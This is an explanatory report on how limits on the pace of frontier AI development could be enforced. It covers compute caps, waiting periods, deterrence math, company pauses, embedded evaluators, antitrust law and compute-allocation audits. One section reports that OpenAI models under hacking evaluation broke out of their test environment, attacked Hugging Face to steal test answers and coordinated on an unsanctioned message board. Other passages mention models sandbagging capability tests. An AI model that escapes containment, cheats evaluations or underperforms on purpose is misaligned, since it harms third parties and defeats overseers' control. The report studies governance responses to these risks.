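# Enforcing limits on the pace of frontier AI development

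## What it means to limit the pace of AI development, and what enforcement involves

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A pace limit is any rule, binding or voluntary, meant to delay the development of AI with a given capability. In 2026, employees and heads of the leading AI companies, and some legislators, called for such limits or for the means to impose them later. Whether a government could enforce such a limit on companies or another government depends partly on which parts of frontier development the limit restricts.

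### What a government could restrict

The main input to AI development is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train, test and run their models. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, distinguishes three uses for it: running finished models for customers (inference), research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer. All three use the same chips, so a government could slow capability research by steering compute towards the other two, without shutting down any chips.

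Capability research includes large training runs, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and many smaller experiments to find out which methods deserve a large run. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and the largest runs exceed 10^25 FLOP. AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do part of this research. The think tank IFP divides the work agents would have to take over into software engineering and "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth trying, and finds clearer evidence of progress in software engineering. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune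 (2026). But the volume of code is a loose proxy for research progress, and IFP notes that, as of August 2026, independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in what models can do.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a group of AI forecasters, lists possible targets for government limits, including the supply of compute, how compute is divided between uses, the use of AI in research, the number of human researchers, and the public release of models. Physical inputs are the easiest to control because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need, and ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Know-how is much harder to restrict. The AI Futures Project expects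 engineers to keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently even if frontier training stops completely.

### Why the demand arose in 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatories the next day and relayed a rough estimate that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. Though a small minority of the workforce, the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

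In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out two worries behind the call to limit the pace of AI development. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable models, which can then do the same. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly for this reason, and that the process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.

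The other was an incident in July. While OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skill, they broke out of their isolated test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, to steal the answers to the test (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The evaluation group METR later found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 had traded messages and files on an unsanctioned message board (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*). Amodei accepted that the damage was minimal. He feared that a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions, might within 6 to 12 months be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The incident is evidence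 of the misbehaviour, but the future capability is one executive's forecast.

A slowdown is also only worthwhile if the extra time helps reduce risk. Amodei thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He thinks today's models can, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. IFP's researchers are more guarded. They find empirical evidence that companies are getting closer to automating their own research, but say the claims that this is dangerous and that pacing is the remedy rest more on qualitative argument. Full automation might only continue the present trend. They still think preparation is worthwhile, partly because a frightened public could otherwise push politicians into a cruder measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

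The people running these companies cite competition as the reason they don't slow down. A company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't, so each has reason to race whatever the others choose, even if all would prefer that everyone slowed. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI industry. Anthropic had already said in June that it favoured a pause only if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped under the same conditions, Fortune reported. In a September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate. Coordination among rivals depends on each one's confidence that the others will comply, which enforcement is meant to provide.

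### The kinds of pace limit

"Pacing" is a vague word, as IFP complains. The bluntest version is a full pause. The AI Futures Project would implement one by requiring companies to spend all of their compute on serving customers, as a stopgap until better rules were ready. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines five principles for legislation, calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Most proposals let development continue under some constraint:

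- A ceiling on training compute forbids any training run above a set size. A rule that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP would be an example. The same figure can do a quite different job: in a framework from Anthropic that The Decoder describes, it helps decide which developers have obligations and caps nothing.
- A research compute cap sets the maximum share of a company's compute that may go to making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70% on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish, which leaves 5%.
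- A waiting period is a set time after a model is trained during which the company may not use it to build more capable models. The same group's best guess is nine months.
- A ban on some research outlaws a line of work at any scale. The group's extreme example is a ban on using any AI at all in AI research and development.
- A capability threshold takes effect when a model can do some specified thing. OpenAI's own safety policy has a "critical" tier, and the company has promised to halt development if a model reaches that tier before stronger safeguards are ready. Several outside experts thought the Hugging Face incident may have crossed it, Nolan reports; OpenAI has not confirmed this.
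- A risk threshold limits the estimated chance of disaster. Under the AI Futures Project's version, independent assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the company would have to keep it below, for instance, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

These rules differ in how closely they track the danger and in how easily an outsider can check them, and those that do better on one tend to do worse on the other. The AI Futures Project considers the risk threshold the best rule in principle, since it slows companies only when slowing reduces risk. By its modelling, a fixed compute share gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, when time is worth less. A nine-month waiting period tracks the danger better because it slows progress more at high capability levels. But a compute share is easier to check than a risk threshold, since an auditor can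 count the chips assigned to a task, while nobody can prove that an assessor's risk estimate of 2% should have been 0.5%. The group concedes that companies would press assessors for low estimates and that a hostile government could use high ones against a company it disliked.

The rules that look most objective also have problems. A fixed FLOP ceiling limits capability less over time, because developers learn to get the same capability from less computing. A company facing a capability threshold may train its model to underperform on the test. To enforce a waiting period, someone has to examine what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research.

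### From a rule to a change in behaviour

Enforcement covers everything that makes a party comply: the authority to decide that someone broke a rule, the penalties, and the will to apply them. It is broader than verification, which means finding out, with a stated level of confidence, whether a party is following the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide an international AI agreement into its rules, the institution that enforces them and penalises violations, and the technical mechanisms for checking and control. They analyse only the technical mechanisms.

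Enforcement requires six steps: a clear rule, measurement, detection, a finding of violation, a penalty and a change in behaviour. Suppose a company must limit capability research to 5% of its compute but uses 12%. The rule must specify in advance whether activities such as generating practice data for the next model count as research. Somebody has to measure what the company's chips are used for, perhaps an auditor with an employee's access to its systems. That auditor, or a whistleblower, then has to notice that the company's declared figure is wrong. A body with the authority to do so must find that this was a violation, probably over the company's objection that the extra 7% was safety work, and impose a penalty. Finally, the company has to return to 5%, and its competitors have to conclude that cheating is not worthwhile. If the company pays a fine and continues at 12%, enforcement has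 failed even though the first five steps succeeded.

Existing AI law often lacks some of these links. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada and India. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions on AI practices in the study, 27 have no stated mechanism for detecting a breach. Five of the nine bodies it classes as dedicated AI regulators, including Britain's AI Security Institute, have no enforcement powers. The study counts legal texts and mandates, not how often anyone breaks the rules, but its findings suggest that legislators find it easier to write a prohibition than to provide the means to enforce it.

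### When a penalty deters

The economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated lawbreaking as a choice that responds to incentives. Public spending on police and courts affects the chance that the authorities discover an offence and convict the offender, and the state separately chooses the size of the punishment. Applied to a pace limit, the same reasoning gives a simple condition. A party that weighs costs against benefits complies when

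p × q × F > G

Here p is the chance that someone detects the breach, q is the chance that the authority then acts on it, F is the penalty, and G is the gain from cheating. The left side is the expected penalty. The probability q covers both the fourth and fifth links of the chain, the finding and the punishment.

Suppose detection is very good but the authority rarely acts, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. The expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.2 × F, or 0.18F. Perfect detection would raise it only to 0.20F, while doubling q to 0.4 would raise it to 0.36F. These numbers are invented, but they show that an excellent monitoring system can add little to the expected penalty when the body that receives its reports rarely acts on them. If p were low and q high, the money should go into detection instead.

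G matters just as much. Fortune put Anthropic's value at almost $1 trillion in June 2026. If breaking a pace limit gave a company of that size an advantage worth 1% of its value, about $10 billion, the penalty needed to deter it would have to exceed $55 billion at p = 0.9 and q = 0.2, or about $28 billion if q were 0.4.

Ordinary regulation can tolerate more undetected violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from Indian data protection, in which a firm saves 100 million rupees a year by not complying but risks a penalty of 2.5 billion and 1 billion in lost reputation. If the joint chance of breach, detection and sanction is about 3%, compliance already pays. The paper concludes that the problem is the regulator's capacity to detect breaches, and rarely the size of the fine. That follows when the penalty and lost reputation total 35 times the saving,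 but that ratio should not be assumed for frontier AI. The calculation also combines detection and sanction into one probability, so it cannot show which is weaker.

The condition also assumes that a penalty can still matter after the breach. A tax cheat caught three years late still pays. A company or country that used those three years to build a system giving it a decisive advantage might be beyond punishment, and if it had lost control of the system, a fine would make no difference. The time a violator needs to reach such an advantage is its breakout time, and p and q should count only detection and action within that time. Gan gives an example in which two countries have paused and the one that is behind starts to cheat a year into the pause. It catches up with the other's frozen frontier in 8.6 months, so an inspectorate that takes ten months to detect the breach would be too late to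 prevent this.

### Companies and states

A government has large advantages in enforcing a limit on companies in its own territory, because it can make them admit auditors, and it can question their staff, fine them and close their data centres. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace development with little setup time, and that auditors inside the companies, backed by government enforcement, should be enough. The US government has shown that it can act quickly. Nolan notes that in 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. But q is doubtful over a longer period, because the government also has a rival. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. As China caught up, the US government would have more reason to overlook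 violations or drop the rule.

Between states, no court can close the other side's data centres. Checking a state's compliance is also harder than checking a company's, because a state can hide things that a company cannot. Engineers are still developing ways to prove even narrow claims. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives the example of proving that certain chips are only serving customers and not training a model. The penalty also has to come from the other party. In Gan's model, the wronged country restarts its own development, which puts both countries back in the race they had agreed to avoid.

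In the model's illustrative payoffs, a country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts. The gain from cheating is therefore 0.7 and the penalty is 2.2, so the deterrence condition is met if the chance of timely detection (p) is at least 32%. Gan assumes that the wronged country always restarts (q = 1), because racing (1.0) is better for it than waiting while the other side pulls ahead (0.6). If it would restart only one time in five, for fear of the race or because its leaders disputed the evidence, p would have to be about 1.6. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no inspection system would deter cheating at those payoffs.

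## Limits that companies set themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed parts of their work in 2026 without a government order. Each company wrote its own rules, judged whether it was following them, and decided when to resume. Outsiders gained a regular role only late in the year, when both companies began to admit independent evaluators.

### Anthropic's delay, release pause and waiting period

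On November 30 Amodei announced three measures. Anthropic had been due to start pretraining its next model in November. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that the company moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) says the company mainly wanted time to improve alignment and to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if its safety progress by January fell short.

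Smaller-scale research and service to customers continued. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the large run waits, which helps explain why Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the resulting delay in dangerous capabilities at only two to three days.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei tied the pause to better filters against misuse. Holding back a model protects the public from its misuse, but the company can still use it internally, where recursive self-improvement happens.

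Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. He wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, while the AI Futures Project prefers nine months.

The evaluators who now work inside Anthropic are the outsiders best placed to notice a training run that started early. An early start would be a clear matter of fact, but the waiting period is harder to police because Anthropic itself decides which models advance the frontier and which tasks count as capability research. No law obliges it to keep either promise. It has been a listed company since November 19, and US securities law punishes materially false statements to investors, so lying about a delay would be much riskier than openly announcing a change of plan.

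### OpenAI's pauses and Control Room

OpenAI's August pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for concern, the attack and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" tier for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. The pause covered only part of training. Axios, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026), described a two-week halt to some reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and its successes shape its later behaviour.

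Whether a partial two-week pause honoured OpenAI's promise about the critical tier depends on whether Astra had reached that tier and how good the safeguards were by then, both of which OpenAI judged itself.

The September pause was broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Models already serving customers were not paused. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. The company also wants developers to write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would ideally be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes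 this as an aspiration.

OpenAI has also built a central system that can stop work quickly. *Control Room* describes how the system tracks every job in which a research model produces output, including output used for training and evaluation. Once someone decides to intervene, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds. The output also stops if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop a model, and reaching that decision can take much longer. Under monitoring rules that Fortune (2026) described in September, OpenAI's safety and security teams should get an alert within 30 minutes after worrying activity is detected, and an automatic pause follows if they cannot resolve it in that window. Control Room is also a tool for OpenAI to stop its own models, so it could help a regulator stop the company only if the regulator had the authority to order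 a halt and a way to check that OpenAI had carried it out.

OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors on November 16, after both pauses had ended, so the public relies mostly on the company's own account of what stopped. No outsider had to approve the restart on October 1.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally long before release, and much of the risk depends on whether the company's monitors cover that use. Testing only finished models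 is also a problem for pace limits, because it reveals little about when training began or how many chips went into research.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Such a right can defeat the right to publish if nobody knows when the company uses it. METR addressed this problem, at least for a review it published in November, with a term that let it disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

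Anthropic's criteria for evaluators exclude anyone who holds equity in the company or depends on it financially. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping other firms adopt AI, so its independence may be harder to establish than METR's. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

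OpenAI's version is more restricted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's promise of employee-level access. The November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give each group the access OpenAI thinks that group's assessment needs. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour only in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge.

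Apollo's terms are the most detailed on what an evaluator may report. Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction on staff conversations could matter a good deal for a pace limit, because an auditor would want to report leads such as an employee's remark that a "safety" project is really capability research.

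The companies also control how long the evaluators stay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, quoted the writer SE Gyges as saying that METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. He also expected money to weaken the evaluators' independence. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so he thought evaluators with the same skills and much lower pay would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were assessing. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed. Karpf was writing a month before METR's team began work, and METR's reviews since then have been more critical than his comparison would suggest.

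### What METR could and could not confirm

METR's review of October 20 shows how much outsiders could establish before the new access began. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They relied solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, although the reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented.

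METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. After reading examples in the internal report that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even with this private access, METR could not confirm that the safeguards worked. A judgement of low risk that rests on limited capabilities has to be made again for each stronger model.

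METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5 and drew on extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, Ortutay reported, and thought AI's own contribution explained much of the increase. METR could publicly question whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it had no power to rule on the question or to make the company act.

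Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors need more than better access. Companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape control. She worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Her point applies more to risk thresholds than to simple pace limits, such as a start date for a training run.

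### The White House accord

On September 29 Nvidia, SpaceX, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. The companies promised "robust internal controls" and partnerships with outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also lists board oversight among the terms. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies' promises are about supervision, and a company could keep all of them while developing AI as fast as it liked.

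President Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) pointed out. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said existing law would punish companies that neglected security. Safety advocates answered that such laws apply only after the damage is done. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to company leaders. His change would give a body outside the company a duty to receive bad news, which the accord does not do, but the agency would still need powers to act on it. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding.

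The accord has had some effect. OpenAI presented its November agreements with assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz found this plausible but noted that OpenAI did not mention an earlier and much stronger pledge by Altman, its chief executive. The accord's vague common standard may have made it easier for OpenAI to do less than Altman had promised.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

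The leading companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing on a common pace, but US antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and courts usually condemn an agreement among competitors to limit output without weighing its benefits. They could treat a pact to train fewer models, or release them later, the same way, and good intentions would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. Courts do weigh the benefits of shared technical standards, so an agreement on how to test models would carry less legal risk than one on when to build them.

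Antitrust law applies to agreements, which gives a company one reason to stress that it is acting alone. Amodei described Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators as unilateral, and wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

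Even public statements carried some legal risk. On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and executives can voice similar opinions in public without making one. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so company lawyers have reason to be careful even if this suit fails. These incentives work against a pace limit, because rivals risk damages if they agree to slow down and a company faces no set penalty if it abandons its own promise to do so.

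Critics of an exemption suspect the companies' motives. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse" and proposes a different structure for safety talks until Washington provides leadership. The suspicion is reasonable because a loosely worded waiver could let the largest developers discuss release dates, capacity and prices, as an ordinary cartel would. In *AI & Antitrust*, the US Chamber of Commerce (2026) found that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department already has a procedure for telling companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan, but its answer would not stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing.

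OpenAI has proposed shared public thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before building more capable models. The company has published how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed over time, and suggests using perplexity with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal specifies neither the exact threshold nor what would count as passing. If companies settled those details among themselves, they would face the antitrust problem again. A limit that Congress imposed on all of them would avoid that problem, because companies do not conspire by obeying a statute.

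### The case for and against voluntary limits

Companies can act faster than legislatures. OpenAI halted some of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, sooner than any legislature could have written a rule. Company staff also know which training run matters and which systems have to stop. Voluntary measures give everyone practice as well. Lifland considers Anthropic's steps inadequate and would prefer an immediate pause, but still sees value in trying out a waiting period. The disputes over redactions and staff interviews should also help legislators who want to write evaluators' rights into law.

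Amodei claims more broadly that good practice spreads through a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Altman's pledge on embedded evaluators is a good example of one company following another, but the narrower agreements two months later show how much a commitment can weaken as it spreads. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a poor trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate.

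These promises have not yet faced much competitive pressure. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading so soon after a stock market debut is weak evidence. Neither company has announced a pause longer than the few months that separate it from its rivals. A longer pause would hurt a company far more, and the company could end it at any time.

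Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition. He points out that Anthropic was not worried enough to postpone going public, and he expects it to revise its proposals whenever they hinder it. Amodei says Anthropic has many times given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. Both can be true, and outsiders have no good way to tell in advance which promises a company would keep if keeping them meant a serious loss of business.

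In the deterrence condition, embedded evaluators raise p, the chance that someone notices a breach. The company still decides whether to act on what they find, and the penalty F is whatever recruits, customers and reputation it loses after a bad report. That may be enough to make the company keep to a two-week waiting period, but it is unlikely to outweigh an advantage worth billions of dollars. Amodei presents Anthropic's measures as first steps towards a law that would also bind its competitors.

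## Auditing a cap on research computing

A law that binds every developer needs a quantity that outsiders can check. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that policymakers will turn to a flawed version of pacing unless someone works out definitions and enforcement beforehand. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, proposes a concrete way to do this. Companies would move compute out of capability research until its share fell below a cap. They would also regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures.

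The disclosures could be useful even without a cap. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any pace limit short of switching off the chips needs the same audit, because a company could break the rule on unmonitored chips. The proposal is still a draft. Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that they had published relatively quickly and were not very confident in any given detail.

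### From a chip log to a published figure

Each company would keep a database of every job its chips run, including how many GPU-hours the job used (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour). For a research job, the entry would name the person responsible, the type of chip, when the job ran, and the code and data. For a model answering customers, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the company later trains on the exchange. Entries would also be linked so that an auditor could trace each job back to its origin, even when an AI agent starts an experiment that starts more agents. Without those links, one step of a training project could look like routine text generation.

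Companies own several makes and generations of chip, so they then have to convert GPU-hours into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion rate can determine whether a company complies. Suppose a company uses 40,000 older chips for capability research and 60,000 newer ones to serve customers, all running constantly. If a newer chip counts as two older ones, research takes 40,000 of 160,000 units, or 25%. If it counts as three, the research share is 18%. The company would meet a 20% cap only under the second conversion.

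Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their conversion ratios. Publication would expose an odd choice but not prevent it, so a regulator would do better to set the ratios itself. SB 27, a California bill that would legally cap research computing, lets each developer choose how to measure its compute. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, object that a developer could pick the method that gives the lowest research share, and that developers with a wider mix of chips would have more room to do this.

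AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Their definition covers experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering training data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. They admit that capability work is hard to define crisply and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company cannot make large capability gains with internal compute it has put in another category.

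The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare machines, chips that are out of service, and new racks that have not started work. An auditor has to confirm that these chips really are idle, since the 7% in the authors' example is more than a third of what the company may spend on capability research after the cap. The example divides one company's compute as follows:

| Use of compute | Before the cap | After the cap |
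|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service that also feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Automated checks for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Because the capability total includes the customer exchanges that feed into training, it falls from 66% to 20%. This frees 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to customers, 7 to misuse checks and 7 to other research.

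Now suppose that 3% of this company's compute, listed under other research, trains a model to find errors in other models' code. The safety team wants it to catch sabotage, but the same model could also grade practice tasks in the next training run. If the auditor accepts the safety label, the capability total stays at 20%. If not, it rises to 23%, which breaks a 20% cap. Dean and Larsen's broad definition points to 23%. That definition makes the auditor's decision more predictable, but some valuable safety research then has to compete with ordinary capability research for room under the cap.

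The company would publish its figures perhaps every two weeks. Each report would explain the method, give an estimated error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, for example, 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn with probability proportional to the compute they use. If mislabelled projects used a tenth of the compute outside the capability category, 30 independent draws would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. If they used only 2%, a single report would include one about 45% of the time, but six reports over 12 weeks would raise the chance to 97%. However, readers could only recognise capability research in the sample if the project descriptions were honest and detailed enough.

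Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their figures through a channel where false reports carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and move as soon as possible to financial disclosures or a regulation with serious penalties. They expect chief executives and boards to check their staff's figures more carefully if a false figure could bring liability. Executives could still lie, and a group inside the company could hide its work from them. Liability for false reports also would not penalize a company that truthfully reported 30%.

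A third-party auditor then verifies the report. According to Lifland, the auditor has to establish that the company uses the visible chips as it says it does, and that it isn't using other chips elsewhere. Employee-level access helps mostly with checking the visible chips. To rule out other chips, the auditor also needs an inventory of all the compute the company owns or rents.

### What auditors would struggle to establish

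Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company that only has to disclose how it allocates its computing has limited reason to distort the figures. Once a cap keeps the company from research it badly wants to do, it benefits from labeling every doubtful case as something other than research.

The most basic difficulty is that some research serves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture, and the company will usually understand a project better than its regulator does. To avoid having to classify each project, the group suggested in August that companies publish the results, and most of the code, of whatever they count as safety research. A company could still label capability research as safety research, but it would pay for the chips while its competitors shared the benefit. However, safety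 researchers might avoid the company's newest code and methods for fear of leaking them, which would make their work less relevant. The group would therefore begin with a safety minimum of about 5% of compute, which would do little harm even if all of it went to capability research, and raise the minimum to perhaps 25% once the arrangement worked.

Companies can also misclassify work without anyone lying. Dean and Larsen worry about Goodharting, in which people improve a measured number at the expense of its purpose. A team with a tight capability budget and a generous safety budget has an incentive to see its projects as safety work. Each classification may be defensible even when the reported total is far from accurate. Dean and Larsen would therefore require companies to state explicitly in each report that they are not doing the things most likely to undermine the cap, so that investigators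 have specific claims they can try to disprove.

A cap on one company's research computing achieves little if outside firms do the research for it. Lifland and colleagues worry that startups could use a large developer's models for AI research and that the results would get back to the developer. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' exchanges. An auditor would then have to examine contracts and data purchases as well as chips, and would have no right to enter the outside firms unless a law granted one.

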